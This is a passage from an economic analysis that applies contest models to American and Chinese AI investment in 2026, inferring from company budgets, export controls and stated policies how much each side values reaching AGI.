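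Neither model covers firms that disagree about the prize. Such firms could place the same market on different sides of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' threshold. Suppose everyone agrees that AGI carries a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe that each firm values at −10. A sceptic that values safe AGI at 2 would put the expected value of achieving AGI at 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10, or −0.4. A believer that values safe AGI at 5 would put it at 2. More computing power might then lead the believer to add safety work and the sceptic to add speed, but the published result is about how resources affect a whole market, and nobody has shown that it applies to individual firms.

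## Fitting the models to American and Chinese AI investment

The models so far predict what each side will do from what it believes. We can also work backwards. If rivals choose their budgets as a contest model assumes, we can infer from those budgets how much each thinks the prize is worth. American and Chinese technology companies publish enough about their spending to attempt this. A first calculation suggests that the American companies value the prize six times as highly as the Chinese companies do, but reasonable changes to the assumptions can raise that ratio to fifteen or bring it close to one.

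### What the companies are spending

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the latest guidance from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which together expect to invest $720 billion to $740 billion in data centres, chips and other long-lived assets in 2026. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that this is nearly three times the level of two years earlier. Some of the investment has nothing to do with AI. In the third quarter, for instance, Amazon's cloud division accounted for only $51 billion of the company's $79 billion total.

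The Chinese figures are patchier. Ganglani (2026), in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*, reported that Tencent spent 81.4 billion yuan and Alibaba 50.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Multiplying these figures by four to estimate yearly spending would be risky. Tencent spent only 13.0 billion yuan in the same quarter of 2025, and this time it made large advance payments for computing, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *一个季度烧掉1319亿！腾讯、阿里All in AI，资本开支双双激增* (2026). Alibaba's spending fell from 67.8 billion yuan in the previous quarter, according to 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*.

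The only figures for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, come from press reports, which disagree. The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion* reports a plan to spend just over 200 billion yuan in 2026. Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) describes discussions of spending more than twice that.

| | Capital spending | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
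| Four American firms, 2026 | $720–740 billion | Company guidance |
| Four American firms, July to September | Over $210 billion | Company accounts |
| Tencent, July to September | $12.2 billion | Company accounts |
| Alibaba, April to September | $17.6 billion | Company accounts |
| ByteDance, 2026 | $30–70 billion | Press reports |
| Three Chinese firms, 2026 | $85–155 billion | Rough estimate |

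The estimate in the last row doubles Alibaba's spending for half a year. For Tencent, the low end assumes that spending in each of the other three quarters was about the same as in the quarter a year before the latest one, and the high end assumes that it was about the same as in the latest quarter. The calculations below use $730 billion for the American firms and $120 billion for the Chinese firms, which includes $50 billion for ByteDance and $35 billion each for Alibaba and Tencent.

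Both totals leave out smaller companies and state funding. Washington helps mainly by speeding up energy permits and reducing regulation, according to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), although it has also taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel. CSIS reports that about 80 per cent of government support for industry in China is local, which makes the total hard to calculate. If government funding added $60 billion a year to the Chinese total, the American total would be about four times as large instead of six.

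Computing capacity is a separate measure, and the official Chinese figure was 788 exaflops (788 billion billion operations a second) in June 2025. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cites this figure alongside estimates that the United States had about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing and China 15 per cent. Researchers often count capacity in H100-equivalents, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines as a chip's peak speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100.

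Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents and cost $6.4 billion, which the four American firms spend in about three days. Epoch AI projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. All these figures are estimates, based partly on satellite images of cooling equipment.

### From budgets to prizes

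Suppose the two countries are the players in a contest of the kind described earlier. Each spends s on computing at its own unit cost, and a rule with decisiveness m turns the two amounts of computing into odds of winning. (In the lottery contest, m is 1.) If the first side wins with probability p, the best-reply conditions are

V₁·m·p(1 − p) = s₁

V₂·m·p(1 − p) = s₂

Dividing one by the other gives s₁/s₂ = V₁/V₂. A 1 per cent increase in computing shifts the odds by the same amount whichever side makes it, so a side that values the prize six times as highly will pay six times as much for that 1 per cent. The ratio does not depend on unit costs or on how decisive the contest is, but in very decisive contests the sides choose their efforts at random and it holds only on average.

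If American investment (s₁) is $730 billion and Chinese investment (s₂) is $120 billion, the lottery contest with equal unit costs implies that the American side values the prize at (s₁ + s₂)²/s₂, or $6.0 trillion, and the Chinese side values it at (s₁ + s₂)²/s₁, or $0.99 trillion. The American valuation is 6.1 times the Chinese one.

| | American prize | Chinese prize | Ratio of prizes | Ratio of computing |
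|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery contest, equal unit costs | $6.0 trillion | $0.99 trillion | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Chinese computing costs twice as much | $10.4 trillion | $1.7 trillion | 6.1 | 12.2 |
| Decisiveness of one half | $7.1 trillion | $1.2 trillion | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Highest effort always wins | $8.9 trillion | $1.5 trillion | 6.1 | 6.1 |

The second row shows why data-centre capacity is a poor guide to beliefs. Half of the twelvefold gap in chips came from the price, so someone who compared only the chips would overestimate how much more the Americans valued the prize. Training a model on Chinese chips does seem to be more expensive. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that developers will accept higher costs and unstable software when they can't get Western chips. Capacity also builds up over several years, so it partly reflects what people believed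 when they ordered the chips.

The dollar amounts are much less reliable than the ratio. They are based on one year's spending, as if that were the whole race. If the race lasted five years at this rate, both prizes would be five times as large. The ratio also has a wide margin of error, falling to 4.7 if the Chinese firms spend $155 billion and rising to 8.6 if they spend $85 billion.

### When a side can't buy what it wants

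The best-reply conditions assume that each side can buy as much computing as it wants at its unit cost. An export control that only made chips more expensive would leave the ratio of prizes correct, since unit costs cancel. But if a control limits how many chips a country can get, the country may have to stop buying while it still thinks another chip is worth more than its price. The estimate that China values the prize at $0.99 trillion then becomes a minimum, and the true figure might be $6 trillion or more. The American estimate stays at $6.0 trillion, because the American firms are still responding to what China actually spends.

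American controls increasingly limit Chinese firms' access to computing power. A rule issued on 16 November 2026 requires a licence to sell advanced chips to data centres in five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. It also requires a licence for large data centres that rent substantial computing power to Chinese customers. Chinese firms had been using such rentals to get around earlier controls. ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access could account for a third of China's AI computing by the end of 2027. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China".

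Chinese factories can't quickly fill the gap. Tencent is considering moving up to half of its planned 2027 spending on Nvidia chips to Chinese suppliers, but their limited production capacity is an obstacle, according to TechNode's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers* (2026). AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory to feed them data. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable supply of this memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* predicts that China's shortage will get worse because demand is growing faster than supply. It uses this forecast to argue for keeping the controls, so it is not a neutral source on whether they work.

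The third-quarter spending figures predate the November rule, so it can't explain them, though older controls were already in force. American firms also face limits. Microsoft lowered its guidance by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

Leasing is another reason to treat the Chinese figure as a minimum. ByteDance rents most of its data-centre space, according to research by the consultancy SemiAnalysis reported in ServerNews' *ByteDance заняла пятую часть мощностей дата-центров в КНР* (2026). Rent does not count as capital spending the way a building does, so ByteDance's effort is larger than its budget suggests. American companies also lease, so a fair correction would need both countries' rental bills.

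### Spending that would pay without a race

A company may build a data centre because customers will pay to use it. Suppose each extra dollar it spends brings back k dollars through ordinary sales, whoever wins the race. The company then risks only 1 − k of each extra dollar on winning, and the prize needed to explain its spending shrinks in the same proportion.

If k is the same in both countries, both prizes shrink and their ratio stays at 6.1. If an extra dollar brings back 50 cents in the United States and 80 cents in China, the prizes fall to $3.0 trillion and $0.20 trillion, and the ratio rises to 15. Swapping the two values of k gives prizes of $1.2 trillion and $0.49 trillion and a ratio of 2.4. If k reaches 1, the spending can be explained without any prize, so we can't infer beliefs from it.

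Both sides show signs of a high k. Rao's article reports that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, expects investment in AI computing to pay for itself within three years. The company's cloud revenue grew 53 per cent in a year. Amazon told investors that its cloud division could reach a trillion dollars in revenue within five to ten years. At a profit margin of 20 per cent, such a business would earn $200 billion a year, and those earnings would be worth about $2 trillion at a discount rate of 10 per cent. Three such businesses would account for the whole American prize in the lottery contest without any AGI.

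On the other hand, the four American firms' free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell 70 per cent in a year to $62 billion. We would expect this if they were spending well ahead of their sales, whether those sales come from AGI or from ordinary cloud customers. The calculation also needs the return on the last dollar invested, not the average dollar, and companies don't publish that.

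### Seven firms instead of two countries

The ratio result holds for two players, but companies make most of these decisions, and they compete with firms in their own country too. If n firms compete in a single lottery contest and together spend S, a firm that spends s must value the prize at

V = S²/(S − s)

With S at $850 billion, this gives:

| | Spending | Implied prize |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $1.15 trillion |
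| Google | $200 billion | $1.11 trillion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $1.06 trillion |
| Meta | $140 billion | $1.02 trillion |
| ByteDance | $50 billion | $0.90 trillion |
| Alibaba and Tencent, each | $35 billion | $0.89 trillion |

The average American firm now values the prize only about 1.2 times as highly as the average Chinese one. In a crowded contest, a firm takes part only if it values the prize at more than its rivals' combined spending, which for Tencent is $815 billion. A firm that values the prize at just over that threshold spends little, while one that values it slightly more spends a lot, so firms with similar valuations can have very different budgets.

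The result changes again if firms compete only with others in the same country. The average implied prizes are $0.98 trillion in the United States and $0.18 trillion in China, a ratio of 5.4. Both versions have some support. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes Chinese laboratories as struggling to survive against each other, while Bloomberg reports that ByteDance wants to lead the Chinese market and challenge the top American companies abroad.

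All these figures describe what winning would be worth to a company. A government may also care about military power that no company could sell, or about harm that companies wouldn't have to pay for. It could act on these concerns through subsidies and export rules, but company accounts would show little of the value it places on them.

### If spending brings the breakthrough nearer

In the lottery contest, the gap can also represent a disagreement about dates. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, delaying a prize by 18 years cuts its present value to about a sixth. The same budgets would therefore fit two countries that agreed on the size of the prize but expected it 18 years apart.

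In the race with random arrival, effort changes the date of the breakthrough. If each side's running cost rises with the square of its effort, a spending ratio of 6.1 means an effort ratio of 2.5. Without discounting, the best-reply conditions then imply that the American side thinks the prize is 4.6 times as large as the Chinese side does. The conditions are equally consistent with both sides agreeing on the size and the American side thinking that any given effort will bring the breakthrough 4.6 times as soon. If they disagree only about size, the American side values the prize at $4.6 trillion, and the Chinese side at $1.0 trillion, for each year that the race is expected to last. With a discount rate of 5 per cent and an average wait of five years, the ratio of 4.6 falls to 3.6.

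Whether disagreement about timing should matter this much depends on when each side pays. In the race where each side pays everything at the start, this disagreement had almost no effect on spending, so a large gap in budgets would need another cause. Much of the current spending is closer to that case. Google, for example, spends about 35 per cent of its technical budget on data centres that last between 7 and 40 years, and the rest on servers and network equipment that last about six. Even if a rival wins, though, Google could still sell the computing to customers.

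| Reading of the same budgets | American prize | Chinese prize | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two countries, lottery contest | $6.0 trillion | $0.99 trillion | 6.1 |
| Chinese purchases limited | $6.0 trillion | At least $0.99 trillion | At most 6.1 |
| Ordinary sales return 50 cents per dollar in US, 80 in China | $3.0 trillion | $0.20 trillion | 15 |
| Ordinary sales return 80 cents per dollar in US, 50 in China | $1.2 trillion | $0.49 trillion | 2.4 |
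| Seven firms in one contest, average firm | $1.08 trillion | $0.89 trillion | 1.2 |
| Random arrival, one-year wait, no discounting | $4.6 trillion | $1.0 trillion | 4.6 |

The ratio runs from 1.2 to 15, but the limit on Chinese purchases means that even 1.2 isn't a reliable minimum, because a side that can't buy all it wants could value the prize more than its rival does. The budgets are therefore consistent with an American believer and a Chinese sceptic, but they don't establish that the two disagree.

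### What people in the two countries say

Statements and policies are more direct evidence of belief, and they suggest that the governments differ. According to JPMorganChase, the Biden administration assumed that AGI was possible and that the consequences would be irreversible if China reached it first. The Trump administration has moved to a looser strategy meant to suit several possible futures. In its latest Five-Year Plan, China aims to spread AI across the economy, science and government under the slogan "AI+". According to CSIS, the theory behind this approach is that models built for particular commercial uses will pay off sooner than frontier models.

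Beijing has also passed up a chance to move faster. After Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, the Chinese government made companies get approval to buy it. Graylin cites remarks by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggesting that none had been sold by about April 2026. A government that expected a decisive prize within a few years would probably have taken the chips. One that expected a longer race might turn them down to give Chinese chipmakers a market, even if it thought the final prize was enormous, so the episode is better evidence of when Beijing expects the prize than of how large it expects the prize to be.

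Policy on applying AI doesn't prove much either, and it isn't clear that China applies AI more widely. CSIS cites a 2024 survey in which 83 per cent of Chinese organizations said they used generative AI, against 65 per cent of American ones, but also a 2025 Microsoft estimate that 15 per cent of working-age Chinese people use AI, against 26 per cent of Americans. China's lead in factory robots is much clearer, at more than five to one.

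Companies fit the labels of believer and sceptic less well than governments do. Fitzgerald counts how often American executives mention superintelligence when they present their results, and found no mentions by Amazon or Google executives in the third quarter of 2026. They justified their budgets by pointing to demand for cloud services. Alibaba's chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence, although the company's budget is a fraction of theirs. What executives tell investors is, however, an imperfect guide to what they think.

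Some Chinese caution is about the odds of winning rather than the prize. In January 2026, eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* described tech leaders as more sober about catching up with the United States, partly because of the gap in computing. In the lottery contest, a side that expects to lose because its chips are expensive will spend less even if it values the prize as highly as before. Its rival will spend less too, so expensive chips alone can't explain why the American budget is six times the Chinese one.

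Another possibility comes from Graylin, who doubts that the first to reach AGI would keep its lead. He notes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, and he puts the gap between the two countries' best models at two or three months. Like the laboratory that expected to copy the winner within months, someone who agrees with him may spend little on being first, even if they expect AGI soon and think it will be very valuable.

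### Doubt or constraint

China's lower spending could mean that its companies doubt the prize, or that they can't buy the chips to pursue it. Alibaba's plans are among the better evidence for constraint. 钛媒体's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调* reports that Alibaba's Wu Yongming said in November that the company might reduce its capital spending and lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032. He blamed changes in computing policy around the world. He also said that demand for AI computing still exceeded supply (李, 2026, *阿里指全球算力政策變化或降長遠建設目標*), whereas a company that increasingly doubted AI's value would more likely complain of idle machines. But customers' demand for computing can exceed supply whether or not anyone believes in AGI.

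The largest Chinese companies don't seem to be short of money. ByteDance planned to borrow $20 billion, but banks offered so much that it raised the loan to $29.6 billion, according to 钛媒体's *字节跳动将获得约296亿美元银团贷款*. It also made $20 billion in profit in the first half of 2026, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. The capital shortage Kwan Yee Ng described may be real for start-ups, but it is a weak explanation for ByteDance's budget.

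The growth in spending fits doubt about the prize somewhat better than it fits the American controls. Tencent spent over six times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, although the controls applied in both years. If they alone had held its budget down in 2025, the budget could not have grown so fast unless chips or rented computing had become much easier to get. Tencent may instead have come to expect more from AI during the year. Its advance payments make the increase look larger than it was, so a full year of accounts would be a better test.

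Changes in the ratio of American to Chinese spending could also help show whether the November rule raised the cost of Chinese computing or limited its quantity. Suppose the prizes are $6.0 trillion and $0.99 trillion and neither side is limited at first. In the lottery contest, if the rule only doubled the cost of Chinese computing, both sides would cut their spending by 42 per cent and the ratio would stay at 6.1. If it instead limited Chinese purchases to $60 billion, American spending would fall to $541 billion and the ratio would rise to 9. A rising ratio would therefore suggest a limit on quantity, unless beliefs about the prizes changed in the same months.

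Fitzgerald thinks the four American firms could together spend a trillion dollars in 2027. If the Chinese firms stayed at $120 billion, the ratio of American to Chinese spending would reach 8.3, and an observer who ignored the controls would conclude that Chinese companies had grown more sceptical. Researchers would need other data to separate the two explanations.

It would help to compare the price of renting the same Nvidia chip inside and outside China, because a much higher price inside would mean that Chinese firms want more computing than they can get. The premium would not show what they want it for, so it would also be useful to know how much of their computing goes to training new frontier models and how much to running existing ones. Tencent says its cloud business mainly runs existing models, and that a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips is enough for this. But Lau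 expects the new rule to delay the next version of Tencent's own model, so the company wants to train models as well.

Spending on things that Washington doesn't control would be even more revealing. A company that believed in the prize but couldn't get chips would have reason to bid up the pay of top researchers and fund work on more efficient training methods. A sceptic would do less of both. ServerNews reports that China has more than 24 gigawatts of data centres in use and another 20 under development. Those totals include data centres of every kind, and many may have nothing to do with frontier AI, so they are weak evidence that a believer is preparing for chips to arrive.

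Surveys could measure the beliefs directly instead of inferring them from budgets. Researchers, executives and officials in both countries would have to answer the same questions: when they expect AI to match people at most work, how likely they think it is to happen at all, and how much worse it would be to get there second.
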